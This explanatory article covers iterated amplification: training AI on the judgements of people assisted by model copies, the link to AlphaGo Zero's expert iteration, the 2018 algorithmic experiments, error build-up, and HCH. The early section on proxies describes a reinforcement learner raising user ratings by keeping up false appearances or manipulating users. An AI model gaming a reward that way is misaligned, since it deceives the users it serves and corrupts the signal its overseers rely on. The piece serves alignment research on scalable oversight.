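# Iterated amplification: training AI on the judgements of people assisted by AI

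## What problem is iterated amplification meant to solve?

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that no single person can perform or judge. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current AI model, and developers train a new model to give the same answer directly. The cycle then repeats with the new, stronger model as the helper. Many writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, began publishing on the idea around 2016 and developed it at OpenAI. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its overseers want, with no conflicting aim of its own.

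Developers know a good deal about how to train a model once they have a way to grade its work, but nobody can grade its work on some of the tasks that people would most like to hand over. Iterated amplification is meant to address this problem.

### Where a training signal comes from

A model learns by adjusting itself to do better on a training signal, which is the labels, demonstrations or rewards that define a good output. In supervised learning, developers show the model many inputs paired with the right outputs, and it learns to produce the right output for new inputs. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a version, developed with DeepMind's safety team, in which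 people choose the better of two behaviours and an algorithm infers what they want from those choices.

Machine learning theory usually takes the training signal as given, but in practice it has to come from somewhere. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that a model cannot learn a task without a signal, and that with the wrong one it may learn something unintended or dangerous. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what can supply the signal and gives an example for each combination of source and learning method.

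| | An algorithm | A human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A short program can add up the score in a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order. Judging whether a car is driving well takes a person, such as a passenger. Most machine learning in 2018 relied on human labels or on rewards scripted by a programmer, and researchers had only begun to explore reinforcement learning from human judgements. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for tasks that people cannot judge.

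The paper gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transport network. Developers could train a model to imitate human planners' decisions, but those decisions may be far from the best available. They could instead train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. The choice also requires value judgements, such as how to weigh one group's convenience against another's costs and which risks the city should accept. Setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network are hard in similar ways. One person cannot do these tasks alone, or take in enough of what the AI system observes to judge how well it is doing them.

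### Why a convenient proxy fails

The usual way around this difficulty is to train on something measurable that tends to go along with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. This proxy is reasonable until a system is trained to maximise it. A reinforcement learner may then get higher ratings by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users than by helping them.

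The rating can be treated as the real benefit plus an error. Among ten ordinary services, the one with the best rating is probably one of the better ones, because the services differ more in how much good they do than in how misleading their ratings are. An optimiser searches a far larger set of strategies, including some that raise the rating and do nothing else. If real improvement is slow and difficult while deception is easy, the strategy with the highest rating will have a very large error. Searching harder makes this error larger. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

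The argument depends on there being easy ways to inflate the score, and for some proxies there may not be any. The satisfaction example is also a thought experiment, and the failures Christiano and colleagues cite to support it are on a much smaller scale. They include a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and artificial life. Still, the worry is that the better an AI system is at optimising, the more accurate its training signal has to be, and that people are least able to supply an accurate signal on the hardest tasks.

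Researchers now treat this problem as part of scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, which is mostly a concern about cost. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Iterated amplification mainly addresses this second problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists iterated amplification among the methods that use oversight to produce a training signal, along with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The problem is still open, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes getting a reliable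 reward from scarce or outmatched supervisors as a central challenge of the field.

### Copying people or optimising for results

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an early outline of Christiano's scheme, described the problem as a trade-off between safety and ability. In her example, developers could train a personal assistant by rewarding it according to how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions. Such a model can discover strategies that no person would have thought of, so its ability isn't limited by human skill. But nobody can specify everything that people care about, so the reward will in practice be a proxy. Cotra warns that even when a proxy is almost right, the strategy that scores highest on it can be disastrous.

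Developers could instead keep the model close to what people already do. They might train it to copy a competent human assistant, or have a person score each of its choices by how reasonable it looks, without waiting for the consequences. Cotra expects this to significantly reduce the risk of a wrong goal, though not to zero, because the model stays within the range of known human behaviour. That also limits it to the range of human ability. Existing methods range between these two extremes, with straightforward imitation generally the safest and most limited.

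If developers can only align systems that closely reproduce human behaviour, how could they build an aligned system that is much more capable than the best humans? Iterated amplification is meant to answer that question. At this point in the argument, it is an assumption that copying humans is the safer course. It is easier to show that copying limits a system's ability, and the game of Go is a good example.

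### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. The second network became better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

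AlphaGo Zero gets past the human level by repeating a loop. It begins with a neural network whose settings are random. Given a board position, the network outputs a list of probabilities *p*, one for each possible move, and a forecast *v* of whether the current player will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, and uses *p* and *v* to decide which lines deserve a look. The moves that the search visits most often receive the highest probabilities in a new list, *π*, which usually favours much stronger moves than *p* does. The program picks its move from *π*. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the loss

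*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, and −*π*ᵀ log *p* penalises low network probabilities for moves that the search rated highly. The term *c*‖*θ*‖² keeps the parameters small so that the network does not merely memorise its games. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games, and the search finds even better moves for the network to learn.

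Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of this training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also measured how much search contributes in a larger version trained for 40 days. The network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. This gap is vast, since a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four.

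Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had described the same pattern a few months earlier and named it expert iteration. A slow tree search is the expert, and a fast network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. They tested this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A network trained to copy the search became about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they then used that network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search would have won it only 56%.

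Anthony and colleagues also find that progress in each round is limited by how far the improved expert outplays the current apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches that expert. In Cotra's account, the tree search amplifies the network by calling it many times to reach a better decision than it would reach alone, and the training step distils the search back into a single fast model. Christiano's idea was to keep this loop but replace the tree search with a person who works with many copies of the model. The same two limits apply to iterated amplification, because a round brings no improvement if the copies together answer no better than one copy, or if the new model fails to learn what the group added.

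### What is missing outside of games

Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between iterated amplification and expert iteration is that the search in expert iteration optimises an external objective, such as winning a game of Go. Designing a transit system has no such objective. In iterated amplification, the objective is only implicit in how a person splits up the question and combines the answers, so the process still needs the person. With an external measure of quality, they add, developers could let an AI system search for whatever scored best, without needing a person to split up the question. OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing a training signal that already exists, and iterated amplification as building one up from scratch.

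Christiano drew the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he posted on 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind's announcement. The loop attracted him because it does not have to begin with a reward function. It needs a way to improve a model's decisions, and if that improvement keeps the model aligned, repeating it could produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. He thought that letting a model that is already close to aligned think for longer might keep it aligned, but that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not.

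This has a drawback. In the discussion below the post, a reader observed that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Another reader asked whether amplification is also grounded, since at the lowest level a person answers without consulting a model. Christiano granted this for the collection of training data but thought a difference remained. A simulated game of Go produces a winner, and so a usable signal, even when both players move at random, whereas a person working with several copies of a model that gives confused answers can produce a confused answer too, with nothing outside the process to mark it as wrong. He said this concern was part of the reason for testing the scheme experimentally.

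### From blog posts to a paper

By October 2016, Christiano had described the core idea, under the name capability amplification, as the problem of using a weak decision-maker many times to build a better one. He was still a doctoral student. He received his PhD in learning theory in 2017, did alignment research at OpenAI, and later worked at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Cotra's outline, which popularised the name iterated distillation and amplification, was circulating by 16 March 2018, when Eliezer Yudkowsky referred to it by title in an assessment of the approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the assessment that May, together with Christiano's replies (MIRI, 2018).

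The paper by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, based on work at OpenAI, followed in October 2018. It reports the first experiments, which used five small algorithmic problems and a program in place of the human. In its announcement, OpenAI called the idea very preliminary and explained that tasks truly beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype. Meanwhile, a nonprofit research group called Ought was gathering evidence on how far real people can get by delegating pieces of a problem to assistants no more capable than themselves, which could not be learned from experiments without human participants.

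## How does the training loop work, and what did its first test show?

Written as a program, iterated amplification takes only a few lines:

```
A = a model with random settings
repeat:
    A = Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

Here A is the current AI model and H is the human. Amplify(H, A) is the slow system in which H works with many copies of A. Distill trains a single fast model on that system's answers, and the new model then replaces A.

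Both functions are placeholders, so running the loop requires deciding which tasks the model should learn, how the human and the copies should work together, and how the new model should learn from them. Christiano and colleagues chose question-answering as the task for their 2018 experiments. They write X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the amplified system, meaning H together with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, taking account of the answers so far. A copy of X answers each subquestion, and H then answers Q. X learns by supervised learning to predict the amplified system's answer without any subquestions. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve training X to earn rewards from the amplified system, but they did not try this.

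The loop resembles a recursive algorithm, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) make this comparison in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, using a toy example in which a model learns to multiply large numbers. A recursive algorithm needs base cases it can solve directly, in this example multiplying single digits and multiplying by ten. It also needs a recursive step, such as splitting 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7. People supply the base cases as worked answers and the recursive step as demonstrations of how to split a problem and combine the results.

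A recursive algorithm would break a large multiplication down to the base case every time, and the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Iterated amplification avoids this by training the model on each level of difficulty before moving to the next. Once the model can do the smaller multiplications in a single step, a larger one needs only one layer of splitting.

### Four processes at once

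*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) outlines the loop as a series of generations. A system X_k answers a set of simpler questions, the user combines its answers into a best guess at the hard question, and that guess serves as the correct answer in training the next system, X_(k+1). Instead of training separate generations, the 2018 code runs four processes side by side and improves a single X continuously.

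1. The first process draws a question Q from a distribution D, which fixes what questions come up and how often. Amplify^H(X) answers the question, and the process stores a transcript of the work, τ = (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A). Q1 to Qk are H's subquestions, A1 to Ak are X's answers to them, and A is H's final answer.
2. The second process trains another model, called H', to predict H's decisions in these transcripts. H' learns what H would ask next and what H would conclude at the end.
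3. The third process draws more questions from D and answers them with Amplify^H'(X), in which H' takes the place of H. It keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. The fourth process trains X on these pairs.

Only the first process uses H's time. X needs an enormous number of examples, and the method would be impractical if H had to help produce every one. H' can produce them instead. Christiano and colleagues expect H' to need much less data than X, because H' only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers, and never has to solve a whole task alone.

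H' needs new transcripts throughout training because H reacts differently as the subanswers improve. The subanswers are nonsense early on and mostly right later, so an H' trained only on the early transcripts would poorly predict what H does with good answers.

The questions in these experiments come with a context, a body of facts that the answer depends on. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the context is a hundred-page design document and the question is about the largest risks in carrying it out. X takes in the entire context, while H and H' work only from the questions and answers that pass between them and X. The scheme is designed this way because it is meant for cases where the material is too large for a person to read. The hope is that H can split the question without reading everything, and that the pieces will depend on smaller and smaller parts of the context until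 each one concerns a single fact.

Breaking a question into subquestions must eventually lead to questions that can be answered directly. In the experiments, Christiano and colleagues designated certain *primitive questions*, such as whether two points in a network have a direct link. When H asks one of these, the software immediately returns the correct answer without using X. The amplified system gets all its information about the context from primitive questions, either directly or through what X has learned from earlier ones.

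Separating the context from the question also saves computation. X encodes each context once and reuses the encoding to answer many questions about it, including the subquestions from H'. This made training about ten times faster.

### How X becomes useful

X begins with random settings, so its first answers are incoherent, and Amplify^H(X) can do no more than H could do alone. H can still answer the easiest questions using primitive questions, and X gradually learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for easy subquestions, and so can answer slightly harder questions. X learns to copy these answers too, and the range of questions it can answer slowly widens.

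At any moment, the amplified system is only modestly better than X alone, and it improves whenever X does, so X is always learning from a moving target. In ordinary supervised learning, the right answers are fixed, so a bad training step doesn't affect them. In this loop, a bad step makes X a worse helper, which lowers the quality of the answers X learns from next. To reduce this danger, Christiano and colleagues used a helper whose settings were a running average of X's over about the last 1,000 batches, instead of the latest version of X. Their early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not slow learning much.

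If training goes well, X's answers approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of H. Splitting problems into parts serves only to produce training data, so X can learn a quite different method that gives the same answers. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

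Evans and colleagues point out that the scheme is limited because an exponentially large tree of calls cannot generally be compressed into one call. For example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single step, even from correct answers. They find some encouragement in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, whose network does not play Go perfectly but still performs impressively against people. Where compression is imperfect, they suggest training by reinforcement learning, or using the slow amplified system for questions that the fast model handles badly.

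### A worked example

The simplest of the experimental tasks is called permutation powering. A permutation σ is a rule that rearranges a set of numbers, sending each number to one of the others or to itself, with no two going to the same place. The expression σ^k(x) means the number reached by starting at x and applying the rule k times. The program that stands in for H splits such questions as follows:

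σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

H halves the number of steps, rounding down, and asks X where that many steps lead. H then asks X to take the same number of steps from there, and adds one more step if the original number was odd. A single step is one application of σ, which is a primitive question, so H can look it up.

Suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2 and 2 back to 1, and the question is σ^13(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, the rule gives σ^13(1) = σ(σ^6(σ^6(1))). H asks X for σ^6(1), and X answers 5. H then asks for σ^6(5), and X answers 1. Finally, H looks up σ(1) and gives the answer, 3.

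H could do this only because X could already take six steps at a time, which X had to learn from answers of the same kind. Six steps can be split into two sets of three, and H can take three steps using lookups alone. The question therefore depends on two earlier stages of learning, first for three steps and then for six.

| What X learns | Example | Where the pieces come from |
|---|---|---|
| σ^3 | σ^3(1) = 2 | Three lookups: σ(1) = 3, σ(3) = 5, σ(5) = 2 |
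| σ^6 | σ^6(1) = 5 | Two answers from X: σ^3(1) = 2, σ^3(2) = 5 |
| σ^13 | σ^13(1) = 3 | Two answers from X, σ^6(1) = 5 and σ^6(5) = 1, and one lookup, σ(1) = 3 |

If X were still guessing at σ^3, H would get random replies when trying to answer σ^6 and could not build up to σ^13. Once X has learned σ^6, H can find σ^13 with two calls to X and one lookup, while someone working from the rule alone would need thirteen lookups. After training on enough questions like this one, X can answer σ^13(1) directly, possibly by a shortcut that H never used. For example, these four numbers form a loop that repeats every four steps, so thirteen steps lead to the same place as one.

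### Which questions to practise on

The example also shows why the distribution D matters. X becomes reliable only on the kinds of question it trains on. If a designer cared only about σ^13, and so trained X only on σ^13, training would make no progress, because H would keep asking X about σ^6, which X had not been trained on. D has to contain the questions that people care about, the subquestions that H asks to answer them, the subquestions of those subquestions, and so on down to the simplest ones.

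The training questions also have to include enough at each level of difficulty. The exponents in permutation powering run from 2 to 63. If the software drew them with equal probability, more than half of the questions would have exponents of 32 or above, and only about 3% would ask for σ^2 or σ^3, which the answers to all the other questions depend on. Christiano and colleagues first chose one of five ranges with equal probability (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63), then drew an exponent from within it. Halving an exponent from one range gives an exponent in the range below, so X got equal practice at every level.

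A designer can work out the distribution of questions D on paper for an algorithmic puzzle, but doing so would be much harder for other tasks. Christiano and colleagues imagine a designer who starts from a distribution D_0 of questions that are interesting for their own sake and has to expand it into D. Since the subquestions depend on how people choose to split up questions, the designer may not know what they are until people have tried.

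### What a realistic case would look like

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person deciding which of two public transport designs a city should choose. The person could split this question into smaller ones, starting with which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each.

The question of usefulness then splits into smaller questions. One is which needs each design would serve well or badly. To answer it, a helper would pick out particular routes and groups of passengers, decide what matters most for each (reliability, say, or price), and judge how the designs compare. Another is how many people will use the system. Answering it means starting from current transit use, correcting for measurement errors, extrapolating the trend, and comparing the result with each design's capacity at the bottlenecks. A third is what delays and average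 speeds to expect.

The question of cost divides into construction, maintenance, and effects that do not appear in a budget, such as disruption during building work and changes to the landscape. Somebody estimating the construction cost might look for comparable projects elsewhere and ask how this one differs. Another question is how to weigh money spent now against money spent decades from now, which depends on interest rates, the returns on other uses of the funds, and how much the city's people care about the future compared with the present.

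In principle the loop would run here as it does for permutations. In OpenAI's intended order, people demonstrate answers to small tasks, a model learns to do those tasks, and people then split slightly larger tasks into pieces the model can now handle. For a transit system, X might first learn to find the cost of a comparable railway, then to estimate the cost of a proposed one, and then to compare two whole designs. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient or complete. If the subanswers help at all, a copy of X that has seen them will do better than one that hasn't, and X can learn from the difference. The case for expecting this on hard questions is a large subject.

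The transit case is much harder than permutation powering, however. Its subquestions include forecasting, accounting and ethics, whereas each subquestion about a permutation is a smaller version of the same question. H can look up the true value of σ(1), but nobody can look up how many people will ride a line that hasn't been built. No formula combines the results either, because combining them takes value judgements. Christiano and colleagues hope that X would learn such judgements from the person's decisions while learning the skills, and could eventually help weigh the considerations too.

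They also suggest that once X is sophisticated enough, H might delegate even the choice of subquestions. Language models can now at least attempt this. *J-Zero* (2026) includes prompts for a model to break a task into three to five simpler subtasks, ordered so that the earlier ones help with the later ones. It also includes a prompt for merging the solved subtasks into one answer, resolving contradictions and fixing obvious errors. In the 2018 scheme, H does both the splitting and the combining.

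### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks, not on anything like the transit problem. A program can compute the correct answers to these tasks, but they trained X as though no such program existed. They could therefore check X's answers without letting X learn from the correct ones. The hand-written program that replaced H could split a question and combine the subanswers, but did not solve the question outright.

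| Task | A typical question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Take half the steps, twice, and one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
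| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | Replace the first `*` with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | In a set of separate trees, what label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way from x to the labelled point, and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

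Each task has a size N, which grows from 8 to 64 during training. In the shortest path task, for instance, the network has N points and 2N links. The size increases whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. This test doesn't require the true answers, because it compares X with the amplified system it learns from.

The shortest path task splits less neatly than the others. To find the first point on the way from x to y, the program puts this question directly to X. It then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. If only one candidate has a direct link from x, the program keeps that one. If both do, it asks for distances and keeps the closer one. The program repeatedly compares X's current guess with an alternative and keeps the better one, so X can start from random guesses and improve even though the question never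 gets smaller. If the answers are inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returns the symbol "?".

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the same tasks by supervised learning from the true answers. They did not expect X to beat these models. OpenAI describes the aim as matching supervised learning while using less information.

### The results

X learned all five tasks through iterated amplification, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained by supervised learning on the true answers. X performed nearly as well as that model, although nobody had shown it a correct answer to any question beyond the primitive ones.

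Iterated amplification saved most on outside help. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that stood in for H, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples for these tasks. Tens of millions of labels from a human expert would be unaffordable.

The two kinds of help are not directly comparable, because a label gives the full answer to a question, while a call to the program gives a decision about how to split a question or combine some subanswers. X still trained on a vast number of questions and answers, but H' and earlier versions of X had produced them. H only had to teach the much simpler task of splitting and combining. In permutation powering, this means halving the exponent, asking two subquestions with the halved exponent, and sometimes applying the permutation once more. H' can learn a rule like that from a few thousand decisions. It is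 far harder for a neural network to learn to compute σ^45 directly for a permutation it has never seen.

Christiano and colleagues expect this difference to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question is strictly easier than answering it without X's help. They also expect the number of calls to be much larger, since imitating how a person splits questions might require something like a high-quality language model. The difference may well persist, but its size can't be estimated from tasks with a one-line rule.

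The method saved labour but used about twice as much computation per question. Amplify^H'(X) calls both X and H' between 3 and 10 times to produce one answer. X then trains on that answer about 10 times before the software discards it, so producing an answer takes roughly as much computation as learning from it. Training took no longer, because another machine generated the answers in parallel.

Both methods relied on starting with small problems and gradually moving to larger ones. Christiano and colleagues report that even supervised learning, which was given the true answers, needed this curriculum to master the tasks in a reasonable time. Later theory makes this less surprising. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a task closely related to permutation powering. The model has to apply k permutations that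 it can see, alternating with k that it has to discover from the data. They prove that if all the examples have full length, the data or computation needed grows exponentially with k for a broad class of learning methods, which they treat as a good model of how neural networks learn. When the data also includes shorter chains, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) can learn the task with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with k. This holds whether the short chains come first or are mixed in with the long ones.

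This result fits well with iterated amplification, which has to train X on easy questions anyway to make it a useful helper. But the examples in Wang and colleagues' proof all have correct labels, whereas X had to learn the harder levels from answers that were sometimes wrong.

### Why accuracy slips with depth

Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy in permutation powering separately for each recursion depth, which is the number of times H's rule has to split a question before only lookups remain. At the lowest depth, which covers σ^2 and σ^3, the amplified system quickly became almost perfect because it needs no help from X. X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate. At each further depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was at the depth below, because it needs several correct answers from X to produce one correct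 answer.

In the earlier example, suppose X wrongly reports that σ^6(1) is 2. H then asks for σ^6(2), and X correctly answers 3. H looks up σ(3), correctly gets 5, and returns 5 when the right answer is 3. H had no reason to doubt the one wrong step, since 2 was a possible reply. The wrong answer then goes into the training data for σ^13, where it can mislead X and in turn spoil answers about σ^26 and σ^27.

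A rough calculation shows how quickly this could become serious. Suppose X loses 1% of its accuracy each time it copies the amplified system, and its errors are independent. At the lowest depth, X is right 99% of the time. At the next depth, the amplified system needs two correct answers, so it is right 98% of the time, and X's copy of it is right 97% of the time. By the fifth depth, where the exponents are 32 to 63, X is right only 73% of the time. To keep X above 99% at that depth, copying could lose no more than about one answer in three thousand.

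Accuracy fell only slightly from one depth to the next, which is possible because the loss from copying shrinks during training. X keeps practising the easy questions while it learns the hard ones, so it makes fewer errors at the lower depths, and this improves its answers at the higher depths. The repeated sharp drops in the accuracy curves come from the curriculum, which raises the difficulty as soon as X is doing well. The calculation is more relevant to tasks where some errors never go away, because the question is ambiguous or the model isn't capable enough. On those tasks, splitting questions through many levels could lose a great deal of accuracy even if each step looked reliable.

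More recent experiments show errors building up in a similar loop. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on easy problems with correct answers, had them answer slightly harder problems, and trained them further on their own answers. They did not split the problems into pieces. The method works because a model trained on sums of up to 16 digits will often get a 17-digit sum right. With the digits written in reverse order, repeating the loop one digit at a time took the model from 16-digit sums to nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit ones.

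The same procedure failed on multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze. Wrong answers entered the training data, the next model learned from them and produced more, and the errors grew into what Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". They could prevent it by discarding answers that failed a length check or did not win a majority vote. The 2018 program's "?" offers some similar protection because it catches answers that contradict each other, but not those that are consistent and wrong, as in the example of σ^6(1).

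The success with addition suggests another comparison that the 2018 experiments could have included. Christiano and colleagues compared X with a model that had the true answers, but not with one that simply trained on its own guesses at slightly harder questions. Such a model might fail badly at permutation powering, where there is less reason to think that skill at σ^6 would help with σ^13. Without the comparison, it is hard to tell how much of X's progress came from splitting questions and how much from its own ability to generalise.

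### A program in place of a person

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified a lot, most importantly by replacing the human with a program. They state that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which people would do it. The program that stood in for H always followed its rule, which was known in advance to lead to the answer. A person may overlook a consideration, phrase a subquestion badly, or combine the answers differently from one day to the next.

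The right answers to the tasks were also available, which made the experiments easy to run and check. In the cases that motivate the scheme, nobody could measure X's accuracy against the truth, and a slow build-up of errors might go unnoticed. The distribution of questions needed little work, because the experimenters' initial distribution already covered the subquestions. Evans and colleagues note that each task had its own fresh model, which only had to break a problem into smaller problems of the same type. A model for the transit question would have to answer many types of question.

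Christiano worried that confused copies of a model would produce confused training data. The experiments give some reassurance, since X started out answering at random and the loop did not get stuck. But the conditions were quite favorable, because every primitive question returned the truth and the hand-written program made no mistakes. A person answering small questions about a transit system would sometimes be wrong, and those errors would affect every answer that depends on theirs.

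The experiments also don't test whether the scheme keeps a model aligned. In these puzzles, a good answer is just a correct one, so X has no values to learn and nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. Christiano and colleagues set out to show that the loop can be stable and efficient with no external objective and a training signal that keeps changing, and they succeeded for these five tasks.

In July 2019, Evans and colleagues could find no other paper that had implemented the scheme, and no published research applying it to natural-language tasks. By then, Ought and OpenAI had run preliminary experiments in which people took the place of the models.

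## What would the process produce if training were perfect?

The models in the 2018 experiments were always slightly less accurate than the amplified systems they copied. Suppose instead that each new model copied the amplified system perfectly, a person served as H, and the loop could run for any number of rounds. In the first round, the model is no help, so the person answers alone and the model learns to answer as she does. In the second round, she can consult copies of that model, which is equivalent to consulting copies of herself without helpers. In the third round, the copies she consults have helpers of their own.

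With perfect training, iterated amplification would lead to HCH, an idea Christiano named before anyone had run the process. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which first appeared in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. Yudkowsky suggested the name, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but knew of no better way to specify precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be.

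### People, depth and rounds

It is easier to build HCH from the bottom up, one level at a time:

HCH₀(Q) = H's answer to Q, working alone

HCHₙ(Q) = H's answer to Q, with HCHₙ₋₁ answering the subquestions

If each person consults two helpers, a tree of depth *n* has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 members. With perfect distillation, each round of training adds one level.

| Depth | People in the tree | Rounds after the first |
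|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 9 |
| 29 | about 1 billion | 29 |
| 99 | about 10³⁰ | 99 |

In the last round, one person consults two copies of a model. Each copy gives in a single step the answer that a tree of depth 98 would have given, so the process doesn't require 10³⁰ people.

The saving depends entirely on distillation. In the earlier rough calculation, a 1% loss per copy left X right 73% of the time at the fifth level. At the tenth level, the same loss would leave X right only about once in 30,000 questions. Copying the amplified system leads to HCH only if the model predicts that system perfectly on every possible input. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that this would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

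HCH also depends on who the person is and how long she has for each question. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Rafael Harth treats these as two parameters, with a different HCH for each combination of person and time limit. He adds that the time she spends waiting for helpers can't count towards her limit, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within it.

This is awkward to arrange with real people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out that a person can keep thinking while their clock is stopped. Ought prefers to give the work to a different person each time an answer comes back, but this loses anything the previous person had not written down. A fast model avoids the problem because it answers almost at once.

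A reader asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine a tree of people solving if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could solve a problem roughly as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, provided that people could also pass each other pointers (described below). He said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Whether a tree can master concepts that none of its members has time to learn remains in dispute.

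### An equation that may have many solutions

Hugh's machine has no bottom level. His definition amounts to an equation, which holds when a further round of training would leave the model unchanged:

X = Amplify^H(X)

Mathematicians call a solution to such an equation a fixed point. Hubinger describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, but amplification may have more than one fixed point.

In an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines having a few days to answer each question and a function J that he can call for help. J reflects his considered judgement if it already gives the same answers that he gives with its help. He shows that at least one such J always exists, using Brouwer's theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem also applies to the set of all possible J,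 provided that J can answer at random.

There can be more than one fixed point, or none that gives definite answers, as two deliberately silly examples show. If H answers a yes-or-no question by putting it to the machine and repeating the reply, a machine that always answers yes is a fixed point, and so is one that always answers no. If H instead reverses the machine's reply, no machine with definite answers can match H, and the only fixed point is a machine that answers yes half the time.

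In the discussion of Christiano's essay on HCH, the reader who asked about the ten-level tree also worried that there might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer to whatever question they are working on. If every copy of H received it, every copy would return it, and the equation would hold. Christiano had already considered this possibility in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he called such an answer a virus. He thought such an extreme outcome was unlikely, because he could answer some questions directly and would have no reason to reply to them with a virus. But he thought milder harmful effects could plausibly spread through the network of questions, especially when people search through huge numbers of possible answers or ask questions that depend on each other in a circle.

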